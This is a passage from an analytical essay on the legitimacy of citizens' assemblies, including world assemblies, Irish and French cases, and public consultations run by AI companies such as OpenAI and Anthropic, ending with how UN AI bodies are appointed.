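Almost everything known about the 2021 assembly's inner workings comes from people with some connection to it. The University of Canberra centre that led the evaluation was a founding partner of the assembly, Curato chaired one of its advisory committees, and another evaluator took notes in its sessions, although the Global Assembly describes the evaluation team as external. The six researchers who wrote the later study of the assembly's influence all belonged to the same team. The evaluators disclose these roles, and their access let them see things that an outsider would have missed. Their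 criticisms are especially credible because they had reason to want the project to succeed. Favourable judgements that rest on their own impressions, such as the conclusion that the assembly "established itself as a potential player" in climate governance, call for more caution.

### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

A second world assembly met online from 17 January to 14 March 2026 to discuss how to feed everyone while limiting climate change. Its 105 members came from about 60 countries and territories and met for 42 hours in total, roughly a third less than the first assembly.

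According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the organisers changed the lottery for the new program: they capped the number of members from each country and UN region, required at least 60 countries, and gave slightly better odds to people in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Curato and colleagues had recommended making sure that the worst-affected areas had members. The better odds move the assembly some way from the all-affected principle towards giving more say to those with more at stake. That is defensible, but it makes the group a slightly worse sample of humanity, and the organisers still call it a "snapshot of the global population". Hosts again found the candidates, this time five to ten for each place instead of four to six. The longer list gives the second draw more people to choose from but does not stop hosts from recruiting their friends.

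The assembly agreed on 22 "calls to action". Rich Wilson reports in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) that each won at least 85% support. One would reserve at least three-quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices. Another would protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. Support for that position rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities. This is an insider's account, since Wilson helped to lead the 2021 assembly and works for the Iswe Foundation, which promotes such bodies.

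He treats the high votes as proof that people given time and evidence find common ground. The votes are too high to be an accident of sampling. But governments have fought over farm subsidies for decades, and when 22 proposals on such subjects all pass with 85% or more, the people who would have opposed them may not have been in the room, or may have kept quiet, as some members did in 2021. Wilson writes that nobody engineered the 29-point shift, but it could have come from selective evidence rather than good evidence. To tell which, the organisers would have needed a second group, drawn in the same way but briefed by different experts.

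This time the assembly had the support of a government, Brazil, which held the presidency of the 2025 UN climate conference. Brazil wanted a regular place for citizens in the climate talks and belongs to the coalition that endorsed the process. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how the organisers presented the calls to policymakers and journalists during London Climate Action Week in June 2026. Neither that account nor Wilson's mentions a government adopting a call or giving reasons for rejecting one. Wilson writes that "[w]hether governments listen now is up to them," and the assembly has no power to make them act.

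### Forty people in Lausanne

National and regional assemblies avoid many of these difficulties because they can use official registers and a common language. In November 2025 EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for the French-speaking part of the country. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records unusually clearly how people dropped out before it began.

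The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people invited by letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 (2.5%) were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers drew 40 members from those 177, weighting the odds so that the group would match the population more closely.

| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
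| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-wing (8 to 10 on a scale of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The weighting corrected for education and partly for politics. The group was less representative geographically, because eight of the 40 members came from Jura, a canton with about 3% of the region's people. The organisers attribute this to refusals and chance, which can easily distort a group this small.

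The organisers balanced the members by age, sex, education and political position, but not by attitude to AI, even though the questionnaire had just asked every volunteer about it. Their report also does not compare the volunteers' views on AI with those of the other respondents. Unlike most assemblies, this one had the data to check whether people with particular views were more likely to volunteer.

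The 40 members produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime. In one proposal, they called for secure funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. EPFL's AI Center had organised the assembly and helped pay for it, and a professor from the centre gave the introductory lecture and further evidence on the second day. By the end, members on average viewed AI more favourably than before.

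None of this proves bias. An independent association ran the discussions, other speakers took part, and the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Respondents to the questionnaire had also trusted universities more than any other developer of AI (57%, against 10% for technology companies), so the members might have wanted to fund EPFL regardless of who lectured them. But members cannot easily judge the neutrality of the people who taught them the subject, and an assembly that hopes to settle a controversy should not take its main teacher from an institution that could gain funding from its proposals.

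Two members of the Swiss parliament spoke to the assembly, but no authority promised to respond to it. EPFL says it will explore how the proposals could enter future debates. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on changing the constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. The assembly's members could use that procedure too, and it would give their ideas far more force than the report does.

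### Must everyone else defer?

All three assemblies only gave advice. The main dispute is over whether such bodies should make decisions, as some theorists would like.

In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object that people chosen by lot answer to nobody. Voters can dismiss a politician who ignores them, so a politician who wants to be re-elected has a reason to listen. Members of a citizens' assembly go home when it ends, whatever they decided, and nobody outside it chose them or can remove them.

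In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont had also objected that such an assembly asks everyone else for blind deference. Its defenders say that we can trust the members because they are like us, but an assembly is meant to change its members' minds by giving them evidence that the rest of us have not seen. Even if the food assembly's members began as a perfect sample of world opinion, they no longer were one after their support for phasing down industrial animal farming had risen by 29 points. A herder in Mongolia who still opposes the idea would have to accept it because strangers who once resembled her in some respects had changed their minds. She took no part in their reasoning and can't know whether it would have persuaded her.

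Lafont does not want to abolish assemblies. She thinks they can alert the public to an issue or show that a government's policy would not survive informed scrutiny. But she opposes treating their conclusions as a substitute for persuading everyone else.

Hélène Landemore gives the best-known defence of citizens' assemblies in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power. If the members change often, many people get a turn at governing over time. She also wants an assembly to publish its evidence and reasons, take submissions from anyone, and let citizens force a referendum on its decisions. Deferring to an assembly would not be new, since voters already defer to legislators on hundreds of laws they have never heard of.

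That last point is right about how parliaments work, but it does not fully answer Lafont. Voters defer to a legislator much as they would to a citizens' assembly, but they know her party and its programme and can remove her if their trust turns out to be misplaced. They have no such power over the members of an assembly.

The larger the population, the less likely each person is to get a turn in a citizens' assembly. Ireland has held several assemblies of about 100 people and had some 3.3 million registered voters in 2016. If it drew a new assembly of 99 every year, a voter would have roughly a one in 560 chance of serving at some point in 60 years. A yearly world assembly of 100 would give each person about one chance in 1.4 million over the same period. It would need about 245,000 members a year to match the Irish odds. A tiny chance of serving is still fair if it is equal for everyone,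 as in any honest lottery, but ordinary people would no longer be taking turns at governing.

Openness also has limits. The Global Assembly of 2021 encouraged anyone to hold a local version, but few civil society groups knew that it existed, according to research that Conway-Lamb and colleagues cite. Landemore's case therefore depends heavily on referendums, and Ireland has the most experience of combining them with assemblies.

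### Six Irish votes

Ireland's constitution can change only by referendum, so voters have made the final decision on several recommendations. The first of these bodies, the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. Later ones had 99 citizens and a chair. For the assembly that began work in 2016, parliament set the terms by resolution, and a polling company recruited citizens to match the electorate by sex, age, social class and region, according to the Citizens' Assembly's note on recruitment.

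| Proposal | Year of vote | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 2015 | 62% |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21 | 2015 | 27% |
| Remove the ban on abortion | 2018 | 66% |
| Remove the offence of blasphemy | 2018 | 65% |
| Extend the definition of the family beyond marriage | 2024 | 32% |
| Replace the passage on women's duties in the home | 2024 | 26% |

Abortion is the case that enthusiasts cite most. Ireland's constitution had given a foetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life since 1983, and most politicians avoided the subject. In April 2017, 64% of the assembly's voting members supported legal abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, parliament passed a bill to hold a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in May 2018. The assembly gave politicians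 the confidence to hold the referendum, but the whole electorate made the decision, so nobody had to defer blindly to the assembly.

In March 2024, by contrast, voters rejected two proposed amendments by more than two to one. Both grew out of an assembly on gender equality and had the support of most of the large parties. The assembly does not deserve all the blame. Its members had wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, in the home and in the wider community. The government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and disability campaigners were among those who objected. The result therefore does not show what voters thought of the assembly's own proposal on care.

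Three of the six votes succeeded, which partly supports both Lafont and Landemore. The defeats support Lafont's warning that an assembly's conclusion is a poor guide to what the rest of the public will accept. They also show that Landemore's safeguard works, because voters rejected proposals they disliked. However, Irish governments choose which recommendations go to a vote and how they are worded, whereas Landemore would give citizens the right to call a referendum themselves.

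A world assembly cannot use this safeguard, because no law provides for a world referendum and no authority could hold one in countries without free elections. In Landemore's defence, only the referendum gives people outside the assembly any power over the result. Without it, the objection that members answer to nobody applies almost in full to any world assembly that claims to decide.

### A promise without a filter

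France shows how an assembly's influence can depend on a president. After the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron set up a convention of 150 citizens, who met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find fair ways of cutting emissions. He promised to submit their proposals "without a filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. Had he kept this promise, the convention would have had more power than almost any earlier assembly.

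The members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals. President Macron accepted all but three, rejecting a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others, and Macron said in December 2020 that the members' text was not the Bible or the Koran. His plan for a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution failed in 2021 because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

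Estimates of how many proposals the government adopted depend on how they count the diluted ones. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up only 10% of the proposals unaltered. *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2024) found that about a fifth had been carried out in full and about half in part or in another form. Even the higher count is far below 146 out of 149, but it is a substantial effect on national policy, and neither world assembly has had a comparable one.

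The convention's members met again in February 2021 and rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. Macron had to explain himself in public, and the rating embarrassed him, so the members had become a forum in Bovens's sense. They could hold him to account because he had personally made them a specific promise. Nobody made such a promise to the Global Assembly, so its members could not do the same.

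The French public had no such power over the members. Near the end, the convention voted on which of its proposals should go to a referendum, and it chose only the constitutional changes and the crime of ecocide. It sent its other measures, including those that would change how people travel and heat their homes, to the government and parliament. It had good reasons, since a referendum on a long list of technical measures would have been hard to run and easy to lose. But the members, who were chosen by lot, could have asked for a public vote on their whole programme, and they chose not to for most of it. Anyone who disliked that programme had to rely on elected politicians to block it, and many politicians did.

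### What people accept when they lose

Whether people outside an assembly accept its decisions is a separate question of perceived legitimacy. The Global Assembly's organisers say in their executive summary, hosted by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, that the public sees citizens' assemblies as highly legitimate because a representative sample, rather than politicians, makes the recommendations. The research findings are more mixed.

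The useful test of a decision procedure is what the losers think of it, because people who get the outcome they wanted rarely complain about how it came about. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports a large number of experiments that varied both how a decision was made and whether participants liked it. Fair procedures made people slightly more willing to accept a decision, but liking the outcome mattered far more. The experiments covered decision procedures in general, but there is no obvious reason why selecting members by lottery would be an exception.

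Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in 15 Western European countries for *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*. Support for assemblies was highest among people with less education and those who distrusted political elites, which is encouraging for the hope that assemblies can win back disillusioned citizens. But support also depended on whether people expected an assembly to recommend policies they favoured. Some of this support could therefore fade after a few unwelcome recommendations.

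How governments respond to an assembly's recommendations also matters. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, described different hypothetical government decisions to 3,102 people in Belgium. When the government adopted all of a citizens' panel's recommendations, respondents thought better of the political system than when politicians had decided alone. When the government ignored the panel, they thought worse of the system than if no panel had met. On this evidence, a government that isn't prepared to act on an assembly's advice would do better not to ask for it. The organisers of a world assembly face the same risk, since most governments have made no commitment to act on its recommendations.

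These studies describe reactions to short texts about imaginary decisions, and people may respond differently when a real assembly proposes to raise their fuel bills. They also concern assemblies within a single country. In a study of Northern Ireland, *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) found that people were more supportive of an assembly when they saw its members as people like themselves. That condition is hard to meet for humanity as a whole. The Global Assembly of 2021 had no members from about three-quarters of the world's countries, so Kenyans and Peruvians, for example, had no compatriots among the people who wrote its declaration.

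## Checking consultations run by AI companies or AI models

AI companies can reach people in far more countries than any citizens' assembly has. The 2026 assembly on food had members from about 60 countries and territories, whereas Anthropic interviewed users of its Claude models in 159 countries during one week of December 2025. But a company that consults the public also controls most of the process. It chooses who may answer, writes the questions, has its staff or models summarise the answers, and decides whether to act on them. Public input can get lost at any of these steps.

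### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Meta ran the earliest of the large consultations. In 2022, according to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment on the company's virtual reality platform. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, helped run it. Meta held two more of these consultations, called Community Forums, on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. Each involved more than 1,000 people from several countries, who discussed topics such as how open chatbots should be with their users and what data companies should keep.

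Participants had time to hear one another's reasons, which a survey rarely allows. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) summarises an essay in which Alice Siu of the Stanford lab credits the format with shifting opinions and increasing trust in democratic processes. But Meta picked the topics, and the forums only informed its decisions. Landemore describes the two forums on AI as one-off pilots and wants Meta to turn them into a standing institution.

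In 2023 Anthropic was training Claude partly on a list of written principles that it called a constitution. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit behind the Global Dialogues survey, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public wrote the principles. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the country, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The average participant voted on 34 statements, about 3% of the total, so most people never saw most of the proposals. Staff merged duplicates, reworded the statements slightly and trained a research model on the result. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

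The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company used one of the public's clauses, about respect for people with disabilities, to train a released model. They rate the exercise at level 1 on their ladder, and say that Anthropic could have reached level 2 by deciding in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles.

Some of the public's statements were also too vague to use. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of deliberation, quotes "AI should be more convenient" and "AI should be controlled and have limits", and blames the organisers for giving participants too little context. The criticism is fair, since nobody can train a model to follow limits that nobody has specified. But these participants could raise any subject they liked, and OpenAI's later work got more precise answers by restricting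 that choice.

OpenAI began in 2023 by granting ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that most teams struggled to recruit people with limited access to digital technology, and some found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news site, found that speech-recognition software performed poorly on Tagalog and other local languages, which made it harder to record what some participants said. In another team's sessions, a small group always objected strongly to restricting what AI assistants may answer, but the majority outvoted them.

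The Odyssean Institute thinks the programme looked like "market research masquerading as a public good", because the grantees could only advise. OpenAI also made a more concrete promise to create a team that would build a system for feeding public input into its models. That team published the results of its first complete attempt nineteen months later, in August 2025.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

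OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and compared their preferences with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. They did not have to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests that a user might make and ranked four possible answers to each from best to worst.

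People find it easier to judge a concrete answer than to write a principle, so this design avoided demands for more "convenient" AI. It also let OpenAI set the agenda before anyone took part. OpenAI chose requests that touched on parts of the Model Spec it considered open to disagreement, and a model wrote the answers. Participants could say which answer about universal basic income they preferred, but they could not use the exercise to say that OpenAI should delay its next model.

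OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI presents this as broad agreement with the document, but acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the text. Some of that agreement might therefore have appeared even if the Model Spec had been worded differently. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

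OpenAI turned those disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written comments supported them. The researcher noticed, as the automated method had not, that participants would want a model to pick up an indirect hint of suicidal intent.

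OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked the participants whether they agreed with the final proposals. It probably could have, because 685 of them came back to rank more answers in a later study (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*).

OpenAI's staff made the decisions. According to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), on the news site LLMBase, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

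OpenAI's refusal on political content is defensible, because a participant who sees one tailored message has no reason to think about how ten million such messages would affect an election. But OpenAI designed the study so that people judged each answer in isolation, then cited the wider social effects as a reason for not following their preferences. An assembly that heard evidence about mass persuasion could have weighed those effects itself.

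OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and app developers can override the lower rules, such as those on tone, but not the highest ones, which cover matters such as catastrophic risk. The public therefore has most influence over rules that people can already change. Ovadya and colleagues' test supports the opposite arrangement, since they think the case for a democratic decision is stronger when people cannot opt out. OpenAI has good reason not to rewrite its rules on weapons based on a survey of 1,000 people, but less reason to leave those rules entirely to its own staff.

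### Interviews with 81,000 users

Anthropic's interviews reached about 80 times as many people as OpenAI's survey. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the company invited everyone with an account on its Claude website, and 80,508 people took part in 70 languages. Claude conducted each interview, starting from set questions and adding its own follow-ups. Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, which a small team of researchers then reviewed.

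The participants did not match the world's population well. About 29% came from North America, which has about 5% of the world's people if Mexico is counted with Latin America. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people but supplied roughly 2.5% of the interviewees. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Everyone interviewed was already using Claude. Meng's formula implies that adding another 81,000 users would therefore have done little to make the results more representative.

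Anthropic first reported that 67% of people globally view AI positively. A day later it corrected this to say that 67% of interviewees had expressed net positive sentiment. The correction is to the company's credit, but the first version shows how easily a finding about customers can be misreported as one about humanity.

A separate survey shows how consulting only users can bias the results. In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) questioned 51,993 Americans, including people who do not use AI, and weighted the sample to match census figures. It found that 64% worried about AI causing job losses. Among people who used AI at work every day the figure was 54%, so a consultation limited to them would have underestimated public worry by 10 points. The gap was smaller on whether the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Of those who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% wanted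 this, compared with 71% of everyone. A company can't know how much the bias affects a particular question unless it also surveys people who don't use its product.

The interview questions mattered as much as the sample. Claude asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" That is a sensible way to learn what customers want, but it invites people to think about their own lives rather than rules for everybody. Claude then assigned each person's hopes to a single main category, and 9.4% fell under improving society as a whole. When asked what could go wrong, 11.7% complained that AI was too restricted and 6.7% mentioned existential risks such as AI escaping human control. If Anthropic treated those figures as votes, it would loosen its safeguards, even though people who have never used Claude would share the danger.

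Anthropic writes that the interviews "reinforced the importance of work we're already doing" and suggested new questions, including whether Claude improves its users' lives over time, but it made no specific decision in response. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a month after the interviews and two months before it released the results. Landemore says a small internal team wrote the document, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts but not from the public. On Ovadya and colleagues' ladder, Anthropic had dropped from level 1 in the 2023 experiment to level 0.

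A model's constitution has to be consistent and technically workable, which is a reason to have experts write it. The vague statements of 2023 suggest that an open call for principles does not produce such a document. But the public could have commented on a draft written by experts, as it does on proposed regulations. Anthropic's survey suggests that many people would want some outside control. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, respondents most often chose making companies legally liable for harm.

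A non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, runs Global Dialogues, so the organisation that asks the questions is not the company that sells the model. Participants answer open questions and then vote on a selection of other participants' answers, so they can support ideas that the organisers had not thought of. The project publishes the data, which allowed Hadfield and Konya to score the survey's samples precisely. But it does not control a major AI model, so it depends on a company or government to act on its findings.

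### Models that summarise

Nobody can read 80,000 interviews, so a large consultation needs a way to condense them. Models do this by sorting answers into categories, as Claude did, by discarding all but the most popular points, or by writing a new statement that they predict the group will accept.

Participants in OpenAI's survey wrote and rated criteria for a good answer to each request. Hitzig and colleagues published both the full set of about 15,000 criteria, averaging 15 per request, and a shortened set with at most four per request, so readers can see what the second method removes. To produce the shortened set, they used a model to help merge similar criteria and choose highly rated ones that did not conflict, and people reviewed the results.

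One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. One criterion in the full set was to include "relevant Islamic context", while another was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shortened set contains neither. It requires a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. All four are reasonable, but they don't show that participants had disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened set often reflects the dominant perspectives in the group.

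They also tested how well the criteria predicted which answers people would prefer. The summary predicted the whole group's ranking much better than individual members' choices. When they compared pairs of answers, the group ranked the one that scored higher on the criteria first about 75% of the time, but individuals chose it only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reports the best-known trial of the third method. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined these predicted rankings to select a statement. Members then criticised the statement, the first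 model wrote revised versions, and the members voted on them.

Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result does not show that the model would beat an experienced facilitator. More encouragingly, the revised statements gave some weight to the minority's objections instead of just repeating the majority's opinion. Members also had the final vote, unlike OpenAI's participants.

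However, a statement can win wide support by avoiding the dispute. One of OpenAI's ten teams used AI to draft policies that Democrats, Republicans and independents would all support. One popular clause, roughly that the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise, had average support of 85%. Almost nobody could object to that, and it commits a company to very little. A good test of a summary is therefore whether it would rule out anything somebody wants to do, as well as whether people approve of it.

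*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues), by another of the ten teams, presents a method that produces a short list of statements instead of a single one. The list is designed so that every sufficiently large group with a shared view has a statement close to that view. In a trial about personalised chatbots, 93 of 100 participants felt that the list of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. The method gives a fairer picture of disagreement than a single text can. It does not choose between the five statements, and a consultation should probably leave that choice to someone else.

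Summaries may also be biased if the model leans towards particular values. Landemore cites a 2026 investigation by The Economist, which compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with answers to the World Values Survey from 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and in some cases more secular or individualist than any society. They also varied less than people do. She concludes that a world constitution drafted by such models could express the values of "one narrow cultural corner".

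That is a reason to check the summaries, but it doesn't prove that they are biased. The Economist measured how models answered questions about values, and a model that gives secular answers could still summarize religious views accurately. Röttger and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models also give different answers when the wording or format of a question changes. A direct test would be to mix 50 known religious objections into 1,000 answers and see whether they appear in the summary with roughly the right weight.

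### Models that stand in for people

Some researchers go further and have models answer in place of people. This appeals to a world body because simulating a herder in Mongolia costs almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to agree to take part.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the most successful attempts to simulate individual people with a model. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and a model then used the transcript to predict that person's answers to a long-running social survey. It got about 69% right. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers, so the model matched their original answers about 85% as often as they did.

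*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker results when it compared about 2,000 Americans with simulated versions of them across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's was about 0.2, where 1 means a perfect match. Detailed information about each person barely improved predictions of that person's exact answers.

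The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting that answer, even if it can't tell any two people apart. Correlation measures how well the model tells people apart, which it must do for a consultation to find out who disagrees.

The simulations in the 2025 study were most accurate for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate. Consultations often struggle to recruit poorer and less educated people, so simulations are least reliable where organisers would most like to use them. They may be even less accurate for people outside rich countries. In early work at Anthropic, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that a model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. When told to answer as someone from another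 country, the model sometimes gave stereotyped answers.

Better models may reduce these errors, but even perfect predictions would not authorise anybody to decide. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a woman in Lagos would support a rule allowing the police to search phones with AI. She has still not agreed to it. If someone had asked her, she could have refused to answer, objected to the question or demanded court oversight in return for her support. She might also have changed her mind after talking to her neighbours. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

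Doctors ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted, even though relatives aren't especially good at predicting it. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that they predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time, close to the figure for Park's simulations. But doctors rely on relatives only when they can't ask the patient, and the law or the patient has usually given the relative that role. The woman in Lagos can be asked by phone, so the medical practice doesn't justify predicting her answer instead.

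Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, in the same essay series as Siu, criticise such simulations for replacing participation with an algorithm's version of it. Simulations still have modest uses before a consultation begins. Organisers can use them to find confusing questions, or arguments missing from the briefing material, as long as they then ask real people.

### An audit in four steps

A company that wants others to rely on its consultation could have an outside organisation carry out these checks:

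1. *Publish the raw input.* Outsiders need the answers with names removed, the exact questions, and the number of people who declined to take part. OpenAI released its participants' rankings and comments. Anthropic released the transcripts of an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, who had consented to it, but for the 81,000 interviews it published percentages and selected quotations. Many of those interviews describe illness, grief or war, so giving approved researchers confidential access may be better than publishing everything.

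2. *Rerun the summary with other models.* OpenAI says that its automated results can change with the model it uses. Landemore suggests using a team of models, whose disagreements could leave a record for outsiders to examine, though she notes that a few companies would still control them all. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share the same secular and individualist leanings. People should therefore summarise a random sample of the answers by hand, without seeing the models' version.

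3. *Let participants reject the summary.* The organisers should ask participants whether the summary states their view fairly, and publish the results by country and by opinion group. An overall figure is not enough. If every interviewee from sub-Saharan Africa had rejected a summary of Anthropic's interviews, overall approval would have fallen by only about 2.5 points.

4. *Record the decision-maker's reply.* Before the consultation starts, a named person at the company should promise to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, saying whether the company will adopt, change or refuse it, and why. OpenAI came closest to this by listing changes that it had adopted and refused. The auditor should then check whether the adopted changes last. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values and retired some sections, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more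 capable and beneficial AI*. Participants from 2025 who want to know what became of their suggestions now have to compare the versions line by line.

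## Checking international AI bodies: who appoints, who can object, who can sue

No government asked OpenAI or Anthropic to consult the world, but governments have given the UN permission for its work on AI. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, and no state called for a vote. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body where the whole world is represented, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

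He is right that the alternatives are narrower. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory group that Guterres had appointed, counted the states taking part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 states took part in none. Newer initiatives are also small. By November 2026, 32 states had signed a call by Norway and Finland to keep frontier models under control, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By contrast, the UN's first AI conference drew delegations from 163 countries.

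But the UN's members are states, and a person's connection to what they decide runs through a long chain of appointments.

### From a Spanish ballot to a UN panel

Spain helped negotiate the resolution that created the two bodies, so a Spanish voter has about as direct a link to them as anyone. Four appointments, all lawful, separate her vote from the panel. She votes for a parliament, which elects a prime minister, who chooses ministers. The ministers appoint an ambassador to the UN, who votes with other ambassadors on the panel's members.

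A voter's influence is already weak at the election, because hardly anyone chooses a party for its position on UN resolutions. Dahl observed that citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in good democracies. The government has much firmer control over its ambassador, whom it can instruct every day and recall at any time.

Control weakens again when ambassadors negotiate. States often bargain in blocs, and they adopted this resolution by consensus, so the Spanish voter has no voting record to check for which governments insisted on a clause or watered it down. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text.

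Vague resolutions leave more decisions to officials. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, and hoped to use a working group of many UN agencies instead. The resolution mentions the working group but does not rule out the office, which now coordinates the secretariat. Because staff from several other agencies help, officials have probably complied with the resolution's wording, but the governments did not get quite what they wanted. A voter who objected would have to persuade her parliament, her ministers and then a majority of other countries.

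Where the government is unelected, the chain of delegation starts with the government, not with voters. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the ministers who instruct China's ambassador. Many of the autocracies V-Dem counts hold elections, but on terms that make it hard for the government to lose. Buchanan and Keohane would give little weight to the consent of a government that abuses its own people. Such a government may still bargain usefully for things its citizens want, such as cheaper access to computing power, but it represents them poorly when its interests conflict with theirs, for instance over police use of face recognition.

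### Forty experts on one list

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) required an open call for candidates, from whom the Secretary-General would recommend 40. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees could not serve. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the General Assembly voted on it eight days later.

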